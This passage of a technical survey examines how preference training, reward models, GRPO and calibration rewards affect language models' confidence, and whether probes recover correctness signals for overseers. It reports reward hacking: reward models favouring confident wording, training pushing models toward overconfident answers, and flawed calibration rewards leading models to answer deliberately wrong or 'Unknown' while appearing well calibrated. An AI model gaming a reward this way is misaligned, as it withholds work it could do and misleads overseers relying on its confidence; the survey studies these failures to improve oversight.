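In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested an assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed them on three evaluations. For a question with two options, this temperature turns a reported 73% into 60%, and 99.6% into 90%.

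This implies that the model's confidence still ranked its answers usefully, although the scale was wrong. Rescaled probabilities could match the frequencies over a wide range only if the model was right more often when it was more confident. With two options, changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the cases, so the AUROC was the same before the adjustment. An overseer with some marked answers could have used the original confidence and moved the threshold. But the result doesn't show that the ranking was as good after RLHF as in the base model. Kadavath and colleagues call the test a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that changing the temperature can't repair.

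OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the best-known example of post-training making a model's confidence less accurate. On part of the MMLU exam, the pretrained model's probabilities for the answer letters closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training. The two versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exams, so a loss of ability is an unlikely explanation. Even models from the same developer can differ greatly in overconfidence. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions were right 93% of the time when their average probability was 0.96, while GPT-3.5's were right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

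A later comparison suggests that the ranking can suffer too. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and its chat version. They sampled 12 answers to each question and used the spread of meanings as the uncertainty signal:

| Samples | Base, TriviaQA | Chat, TriviaQA | Base, Natural Questions | Chat, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
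| 12 from one wording | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| 2 from each of 6 wordings | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

The figures are AUROC values on two sets of factual questions. Rephrasing the question recovered about half of what the chat model had lost, without more samples, and made little difference to the base model.

The change of scale may still explain part of this loss. Twelve samples are too few to reliably separate an answer with 99% probability from one with 99.9%, because the model will usually repeat either answer all 12 times. Exact probabilities would separate them, so comparing those from both Llama models would show how much of the ranking was really lost.

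### Do reward models favour confident wording?

The reward model scores any confidence stated in an answer along with the rest of the text, so a bias towards confident wording can enter training directly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang et al., 2024) tested for this bias using answers from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing reward models. It compared two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with one from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad.

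Leng and colleagues then trained Llama3-8B with PPO in four ways. In the plain version, the training prompts did not ask for a confidence score. The second version kept the same reward model but asked for a score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The third also retrained the reward model to give more reward for high confidence on preferred answers and for low confidence on rejected ones. The fourth removed the stated confidence s, scored the bare answer, and then adjusted the reward:

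$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

Here r̂ is the score of the bare answer and r̄ is a running average of such scores. The table shows the results for stated confidence on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the model answered without chain-of-thought:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.718 | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Plain PPO | 0.764 | 0.173 | 0.582 |
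| PPO with confidence questions | 0.775 | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| The same, with a retrained reward model | 0.771 | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO with an adjusted reward | 0.770 | 0.046 | 0.584 |

The second and third rows use the same algorithm and the same reward model. Adding confidence questions let the bias affect training, and the stated confidence became almost useless for finding errors. In the third row, accuracy and ECE add up to 0.997, as they would if the model claimed to be nearly 100% sure almost every time. This version's AUROC without chain-of-thought was between 0.50 and 0.52 across all six test sets.

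Both repairs reduced ECE, but neither raised AUROC above the level of the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. The adjusted reward also isn't a proper scoring rule, because it is linear in s. When an answer's expected score is above average, stating 100% maximizes the expected reward, even if 70% would be more honest.

### How much harm does the preference stage add?

The comparisons with base models do not isolate the effect of preference training, because the GPT-4 and Llama 2 chat models also went through supervised fine-tuning. Some evidence suggests that RLHF adds little harm after supervised fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues found no significant further damage, though they used LoRA, which limits how much a model changes. Leng and colleagues write that plain PPO made calibration worse, but their figures are mixed. For Llama3-8B, plain PPO reduced ECE in 9 of 12 comparisons.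 For Mistral-7B without chain-of-thought, it raised ECE on 5 of 6 test sets, but never by more than 0.017.

A model's ECE can fall because the model becomes more accurate, even if it doesn't become more cautious. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, plain PPO raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B with chain-of-thought from 0.548 to 0.739, while its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. Accuracy and ECE add up to nearly 1 both before and after PPO, so the model was probably stating almost complete certainty each time. Supervised fine-tuning had already left its stated confidence so high that RLHF could raise it little further.

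Leng and colleagues tested two pairs of ready-made models on CommonsenseQA. The models trained only with supervised fine-tuning used a wide range of confidence scores, while their counterparts trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ones.

The effect on confidence probably depends more on which answers are preferred than on the use of preferences itself. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) ranks a model's answers by the model's own token-level confidence and trains on these rankings instead of human judgements. This improved calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy. The formula for the optimum implies that rewarding answers that already have high confidence should make the probabilities more extreme, so the method may work best on models that start out underconfident.

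### Is it better to ask the model?

Many chatbots don't reveal token probabilities. An overseer can sample several answers and measure how often they agree, or ask the model how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared the two on five chatbots. For the first signal, they sampled ten answers and took the share that agreed with the most common one. For the second, they asked for four guesses with a probability for each and took the most probable guess. The results for TriviaQA were as follows:

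| Model | Calibration error, samples | Calibration error, stated | Selective accuracy, samples | Selective accuracy, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.959 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.869 | 0.896 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.890 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.915 | 0.814 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.069 | 0.865 | 0.816 |

The calibration error is a squared version of ECE, so it isn't comparable with the ECE figures above. Selective accuracy is the accuracy when the system answers only the questions it is most confident about, averaged over all possible cut-offs.

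For the first three models, stated confidence was better on both measures. For Llama 2, stated confidence had less than half the calibration error but was worse for choosing which answers to trust, so an overseer who looked only at calibration error would have picked the worse trigger. Part of the difference may come from the answers themselves, because asking a model for four guesses can change its first choice.

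Asking the model for several guesses often improved its calibration. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.201 when it gave one guess and 0.056 when it gave four. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, its error with four guesses was still 0.198, although this was much better than the 0.445 from estimating confidence by sampling. Chain-of-thought prompting did not improve the calibration of stated confidence.

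These are old models, and newer work is more cautious about asking models for their confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write in 2026 that stated confidence is only sometimes better calibrated than raw probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still finds overconfidence in models that reason at length. Their stated confidence is initially concentrated in a narrow range, so reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence rarely samples other values. The paper first broadens the range with supervised fine-tuning, which improved calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

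### Disagreement between reward models

The reward model can also be wrong. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that score well but are actually bad, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used their disagreement as a warning. Their reward for an answer is

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_k).$$

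Suppose four reward models give an answer 4 points and the fifth gives it −1. The mean is 3 and the variance is 4, so subtracting λ = 0.5 times the variance lowers the reward to 1. An answer that all five score at 2 keeps its reward of 2 and now ranks higher. A stricter version uses the lowest score, which is −1 for the first answer.

In the experiment, a larger reward model stood in for human judgement, and 25% of the training labels were wrong. Both versions prevented overoptimisation when a system picked the best of up to 12,500 sampled answers. With PPO, they also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. PPO with a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

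An overseer could also keep the reward models after training and send answers on which they disagree to a reviewer. But preference training leaves the scores for each prompt undetermined up to a constant, so models can appear to disagree when they don't. If one model scores two answers at 3 and 1 and another scores them at 13 and 11, they agree completely about the preference, yet the variance of each answer's score is 25. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a term to the loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Using several reward models also takes more compute, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate uncertainty with only one.

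Eisenstein and colleagues also tested how different the reward models need to be. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed more as RLHF changed the language model's answers, especially if they had been pretrained separately. In a summarisation task, reward models picked the best of 64 samples, and a larger T5-XXL reward model scored that pick against the original model's summary. The pick scored higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose it, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90% for one with separate pretraining.

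Reward models shared errors even when they were pretrained separately. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Rewarding quality doubled the length of summaries, while rewarding factual accuracy made them short, with fewer numbers. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so differences in their scores could not reveal the problem. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that adding more reward models brings the result closer to what their average reward would produce. This removes independent errors but leaves any bias that all the models share. Comparing how often lists appeared in the assistant's answers and in the preference data would have revealed the change.

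## What does training on checkable rewards do to confidence, and can the reward repair it?

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks an answer against a known solution or runs a test on it. This removes the reward model's biases, such as a preference for confident wording. But the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however sure the model was of its answer.

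The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeekMath introduced. It handles each question in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of G answers.
2. The program gives each answer i a reward r_i.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward r̄ and divides by its standard deviation σ, which gives the advantage A_i = (r_i − r̄)/σ.
4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, with the same kind of limit on each step as in PPO.

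If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The division by σ affects how long training keeps raising a probability. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that, with large groups, GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. For a question with one right and one wrong answer, this changes the average update to the logit from p(1 − p) to √(p(1 − p)). When the right answer is already almost certain, at p = 0.99, the update is about 0.1 instead of 0.01.

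GRPO also gives every wrong answer in a group the same penalty, regardless of the probability the model assigned to it. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) tracked wrong answers while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and found that a substantial share became much more probable than they were under the reference model.

### Why guessing pays

A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing scores about 0.003 on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that declining to answer is never the best response under any such right-or-wrong scoring. The paper mainly criticizes benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular ones it examines score answers this way. The same arithmetic applies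 when the score is a training reward.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive only if p is above t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would lose one point on average, so the model does better to say "I don't know". An overseer could use that reply as a trigger, but right-or-wrong marking trains the model not to give it.

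### One model, three kinds of training

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison of training methods. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same 35,000 examples, for 1,600 steps each, and tested it on seven benchmarks of the same kinds as the training data. On four of these, the model chose a label, and its confidence was the probability of that label relative to the other options. On the other three, which covered mathematics and factual questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct, and its confidence was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". Both measures are token probabilities, so the experiment does not test stated confidence.

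| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but on average both reduced ECE, and GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged. Only DPO's lower AUROC supports the claim. Elsewhere, they attribute the lower ECE to the higher accuracy, the same effect as in Llama3-8B after PPO.

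That explanation doesn't work for TriviaQA, where GRPO left accuracy at 54% but reduced ECE from 0.255 to 0.191. The researchers sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence. The original model gave "Yes" a probability of 98% in a group where only 34% of the answers were right. After GRPO, the probability of "Yes" was 1% in a group with 44% right and 96% in a group with 67% right. GRPO had trained the model on this Yes-or-No task with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. The best policy under that reward is to say "Yes" whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, and the model learned almost exactly that. Supervised fine-tuning with log loss on the same verdicts produced a model that gave "Yes" a probability of 46% in a group with 44% right.

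The comparison is unusually clean for these one-word outputs, because the examples are the same and the main difference is between log loss and reward. It is less clean for DPO, because the rejected answer in each pair for the mathematics and factual questions was an empty string rather than a wrong answer. DPO's AUROC on the mathematics problems fell from 0.773 to 0.629, but training with real wrong answers might have given a better result.

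The original model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair such a model and that more GRPO does not, but it cannot show how much harm the first round did. The results of reinforcement learning also vary. Of the four other finished models Xie and colleagues tested, GLM-4 9B had an ECE of only 0.016 to 0.086 on the four label tasks.

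### A threshold that hardly does anything

Xie and colleagues also used the model's confidence to decide when to retrieve documents. The model first answered TriviaQA questions from memory. If its confidence was below a threshold, the system retrieved documents, let the model answer again and kept the more confident answer. An overseer could use the same rule to decide when to call a human reviewer.

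| Threshold | Original: questions sent for retrieval | Original: accuracy gain | Fine-tuned: questions sent for retrieval | Fine-tuned: accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 25.0% | 9.1 points | 1.6% | 0.8 points |
| 0.70 | 29.0% | 10.2 points | 57.6% | 18.8 points |
| 0.90 | 30.6% | 10.6 points | 83.5% | 19.7 points |

Raising the confidence threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 barely changed how often the original model retrieved documents, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. With the threshold at 0.70, the fine-tuned model got 95% of the gain from always retrieving, with 58% as many retrievals.

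When the two models retrieved about equally often, the difference was small. The original gained 7.9 points by retrieving on 21.5% of questions, and the fine-tuned model gained 8.3 points by retrieving on 19.4%. The original's more confident answers were still more likely to be correct. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, the upper nine of its ten confidence groups all had an average confidence of 1.000 to three decimal places, but accuracy rose from 65% in the lowest of these to almost 100% in the highest. A threshold such as 0.9999 might therefore have made the original model retrieve more often, but the published thresholds stop at 0.90. Fine-tuning gave the engineer a usable confidence scale and somewhat better ranking.

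### When the update rule is at fault

GRPO can produce overconfidence even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a random yes-or-no outcome and rewarded them with the log-likelihood of the actual outcome.

Their first test used 20 categories of question, each with its own true probability, and a tiny model that could report any whole percentage from 1 to 99. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. They compared GRPO with PPO, with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by σ, and with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group.

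| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | ECE, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

In the artificial task, the model trained with GRPO gave a probability of 99% for every category with a true probability above one half and 1% for every category below it. Accuracy was about the same for all four algorithms. The limit on each update step, which PPO and GRPO share, did not affect calibration.

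A group of two predictions shows how dividing by σ causes this. Suppose the true probability is 70% and the predictions are 70% and 90%. The 90% prediction gets a slightly higher reward when the event happens and a much lower one when it doesn't, so the 70% prediction has the higher average reward. But with only two rewards, dividing by σ turns any gap between them into advantages of +1 and −1, however large or small the gap is. The 90% prediction then has an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training reinforces it. The effect is less extreme in larger groups, but it grows as the predictions move upwards, because the rewards then vary more when the event doesn't happen, and the division shrinks the penalty for predicting too high by more.

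Bereket and Leskovec calculated the advantages for a squared-error reward and found a similar bias, though they didn't train a model with that reward. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events, proves that dividing by σ shifts the best forecast away from the true probability unless σ is the same for every possible outcome. It therefore leaves the division out.

PPO and RLOO also use policy gradients, so these results show that policy gradients alone don't cause the bias. Every model in the experiment was trained with a proper scoring rule, so the results don't show whether PPO would be calibrated if answers were only marked right or wrong. The bias also depends on all the predictions in a group being scored against the same outcome. When a model answers a mathematics problem several times, the group usually contains both right and wrong answers, which share a single σ. If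 the group is large, dividing by σ should then change the size of the update but not which confidence gets the highest reward.

### A reward for accurate confidence

The obvious repair is to make the model state a confidence q and include it in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this in a method called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

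$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is therefore highest when the model states q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

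Other combinations can make a deliberately wrong answer the better choice, because a model can be perfectly calibrated about an answer it knows to be wrong. With H(p) for the entropy in natural units, the possibilities compare as follows:

| Reward | Expected reward at q = p | A deliberately wrong answer pays more when |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus squared error | p² | never |
| Squared error alone, as a penalty | −p(1 − p) | p is anywhere between 0 and 1 |
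| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 2p² − p | p is below 50% |
| Correctness plus log score | p − H(p) | p is below about 65% |

Giving the log score a smaller weight k does not completely solve the problem. The expected reward then changes with p at the rate

$$1 + k\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is negative for small enough p, because the logarithm has no lower bound. Close to zero, a slightly better answer therefore always earns less. For the squared error with weight k, the rate is 1 − k(1 − 2p), which is never negative if k is at most 1.

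### Do models learn to answer wrongly?

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained without dividing by σ, which avoids the bias in GRPO. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-3B only for how well its confidence scored, using either the log score or the squared error, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

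Adding a reward for correctness gave more selective failures. In one dataset, HotpotQA-Modified, questions require several passages of text, some of which the researchers had removed:

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
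| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The relative loss was largest on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. Towards the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. An overseer would see well-calibrated confidence but would have to review many questions that the model could have answered. The same two flawed rewards did little harm on another mathematics dataset. Reducing the weight of the log score to 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, also kept accuracy close to normal. With that weight, a deliberate error raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is very small, and Tan and colleagues suggest limiting the allowed confidence values to remove even that incentive.

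*Scaling with Confidence* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in Llama-3.2-3B. Training on squared error alone reduced the model's accuracy from 37.2% to 13.1% but gave it an ECE of 0.060, the lowest of the methods compared on that test. RLCR reached 43.3% accuracy with an ECE of 0.072. The squared-error reward didn't cause the same failure in a Qwen model, whose accuracy rose from 45.3% to 55.0%, although a reward for correctness alone raised it to 66.6%.

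Among safe rewards, an engineer can also choose whether to penalise overconfidence or underconfidence more. Tan and colleagues designed a range of proper rewards that vary this balance, and the trained models mostly leaned in the expected direction. A reward that is harsher on overconfidence would suit an overseer who prefers unnecessary reviews to missed errors. But the reward harshest on overconfidence reduced accuracy on easy questions in one mathematics dataset from 53% to 33%, even though it should not have encouraged wrong answers.

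### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on a similarly modified HotpotQA, then tested it on that dataset and six others. They measured the confidence the model stated, except in the third row, where the confidence comes from a classifier, a second language model they trained to predict whether the answers were right.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
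|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training for correctness reduced ECE on HotpotQA but left stated confidence useless for finding errors. Accuracy and ECE again add up to 1.00, a sign that the model almost always stated near-total certainty. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose. RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and made stated confidence informative. It also ranked answers on unfamiliar tasks better than the classifier did, without a second model.

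An ECE of 0.21 on the other datasets is still high, and the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. On mathematics, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but the separate classifier matched that ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78 vs. 0.67).

RLCR also asks the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without the analysis, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 and used less than half as many tokens. The model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.34 even when prompted to write the analysis. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

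### Confidence values that training rarely tries

A good reward can still fail if the model never tries the right confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three current models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many of the answers were wrong. If the model states confidence value i with probability π_i, and u_i is that value's expected reward, the update to its logit is

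$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u),$$

where ū is the average reward over all the values.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model's stated confidence is 95% in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 30% in the remaining one. The accurate report earns 0.42 more reward on average, but the update towards it is only about 0.0004. If the model gave each report half the time, the update would be 0.11, or 250 times larger. With groups of eight answers, only about one group in 125 would contain the accurate report.

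This explains how RLCR can reduce ECE without teaching the model to tell hard questions from easy ones. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's success rate was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

In CalibSFT, the paper's preliminary fine-tuning stage, the model writes 50 answers to each question. Each answer's target confidence is halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 80% for the right answers and 30% for the wrong ones, so the average target is still 60%. The training set has an equal number of examples for each target value. The model learns to state the target confidence for both right and wrong answers, but it learns to imitate the reasoning only in the right ones.

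| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR alone | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT alone improved calibration on unfamiliar tasks but made the ranking worse. Adding RLCR made the ranking better than it was before CalibSFT. CalibSFT also improved ECE and AUROC when combined with four other kinds of confidence training, so the benefit doesn't depend on RLCR's reward.

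*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) avoids the sampling problem. Its system reserves two tokens and reads confidence from their relative probability. Training can adjust that probability directly through a regression loss, so the model doesn't have to write the right number by chance before it can learn from it.

### Does this also repair the token probabilities?

RLCR rewards only stated confidence, so the token probabilities need not improve with it. On the earlier inputs, whose label is "yes" 60% of the time, a model that has learned from RLCR to state accurate confidence earns an average of 0.6² = 0.36 for "yes, 60% sure" and 0.16 for "no, 40% sure". The gap is 0.20, the same as under right-or-wrong marking, so training still drives the probability of the token "yes" towards 100%, even while the model correctly writes that it is 60% sure. The probability of the tokens in "60%" should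 also rise towards 100%, because it reflects how consistently the model writes that number.

Token probabilities are also hard to interpret for long answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measures token-based confidence as the product of the answer's token probabilities. A 500-token answer with a probability of 99% for each token would have a confidence of about 0.7%, even if it were certain to be right.

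Token probabilities and stated confidence can also differ in usefulness. In the HotpotQA model that Damani and colleagues trained only for correctness, the average probability of the final answer's tokens had an ECE of 0.36, almost the same as stated confidence. But the average token probability had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.50 for stated confidence and 0.69 for stated confidence after RLCR. An overseer with access to those probabilities could have ranked the answers without any new training, though on mathematics their AUROC was only 0.52.

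These token probabilities come from the ordinary model, not the one trained with RLCR, so they don't test the prediction from the yes-or-no example. The paper on CalibSFT comes closer to testing it, reporting that adding CalibSFT before RLCR also improves calibration when confidence comes from token probabilities or agreement between samples. A direct test would compare one model's token probabilities before and after RLCR, on questions where its stated confidence has become accurate.

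## Does the network still hold the information when its output does not show it?

Training for correctness alone left the HotpotQA model's stated confidence useless for finding errors, but its token probabilities still ranked its answers fairly well. A probe can test whether the activations from which the network computes those probabilities still separate right answers from wrong ones. If they do, an overseer with access to the network can recover a signal that its output no longer gives.

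### How to train a probe

The usual probe is a logistic regression on one hidden state h, the list of numbers that one layer computes at one token:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b).$$

The engineer lets the model answer some questions, marks the answers, and adjusts w and b to minimise log loss, keeping the network's weights fixed. Since log loss is a proper scoring rule, the probe's probabilities should be roughly calibrated on new questions of the same kind, regardless of the reward used to train the network.

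Choosing the layer that scores best on the test questions favors layers that did well by chance, so *LUMOS* (2026) chooses the layer on separate development questions. Hidden states from the same piece of reasoning also resemble each other. To keep them from appearing in both training and test data, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) divides the questions into five groups and tests each group with a probe trained on the other four. Its probes predict whether a hidden state copied from a written-out solution will let the model answer directly, which happens for 17% of states in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper trains the probes on equal numbers of successes and failures. This does little harm to AUROC, but it multiplies the predicted odds by about 4.9, so a state with a 17% chance of success gets a probability of 50%. Calibrated probabilities require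 correcting for this shift.

### What else could explain a high score

A probe might learn to solve a problem itself instead of reading what the network has computed. One check is to fit the same probe to a network that cannot solve the problem. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave language models six names, each paired with a task, then some distracting text, and asked which task went with one of the names. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, probe accuracy was 26% early in pretraining and 97% at the end. The network was the same size throughout, so the probe was not solving the problem unaided.

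The probe may also rely on a shallow cue. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a probe to predict, before the model writes any code, whether the program will pass its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, but prompt length alone reached 0.657, so the paper also tests hidden states with the linear effect of length removed. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), the cue was the mere presence of an answer. A direction found in Gemma-2-2B by comparing questions with the right answer and questions with no answer picked the right option only 27.6% of the time. Comparing right answers with wrong ones raised this to 66.5%.

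If the probe reads hidden states from the middle of a chain of reasoning, the text may already reveal the answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) removed such cases and still predicted correctness after 48 tokens with an AUROC of 0.758, though only 45 of the remaining answers were wrong. The paper reports that, across questions, hidden states did not outperform every method that reads only the visible text.

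A probe that is right when the model is wrong may be using information that is also in the model's output scores, so it needs to be compared with a classifier that sees only those scores. Suppose a model scores two options as (0, −1) when the second is right and (0, −2) when the first is right. It always picks the first, but the second score always identifies the correct answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore fitted one classifier to the final hidden state and another to the model's scores for the candidate tasks. They found no detectable difference between the two on the questions that the trained model got wrong. Both classifiers were right less than a fifth of the time, close to guessing among six tasks, so this was a weak test. In another test, on the values of variables in Python programs, the probe did not beat the model's own scores in any of six models. An engineer should try the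 full set of output scores before building a probe.

### Predicting "I know"

Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict, before answering, whether it would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and gave the question one label per answer, so a question answered correctly 20 times got 20 "I know" labels and 10 "I don't know" labels. They then trained an added output unit, along with the rest of the network, to predict these labels. Because the whole network was trained, the experiment shows what a pretrained model can easily learn about its own answers, rather than what it held beforehand.

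The table gives results for their 52-billion-parameter model. The second version also trained on arithmetic, LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) and Python functions. Neither version trained on GSM8K.

| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
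| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the version trained on trivia ranked questions very well, but its poor Brier score shows that the scale of its probabilities did not transfer. On LAMBADA, it gave low probabilities to almost everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always reporting 50%. A review threshold chosen on trivia would have sent nearly every LAMBADA question to a person.

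Some transfer results were more encouraging. The model's predicted chance of knowing the answer to a question about a rodeo hall of fame rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article, even though the model had never trained on questions with articles attached.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned about itself or just about which questions are hard. They compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data, on questions that only one of them could answer. Each model gave a higher probability to the questions it could answer than to the other model's, but the differences were only 5.5 and 6.8 percentage points, so most of the signal seems to be general difficulty. The signal is still useful for routing hard questions to a reviewer, but it will miss gaps specific to one model.

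### Learning from the spread of answers

Marking answers is expensive. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train on the variety of the model's own answers instead. The model writes ten answers to a question, and a second language model groups those that imply each other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

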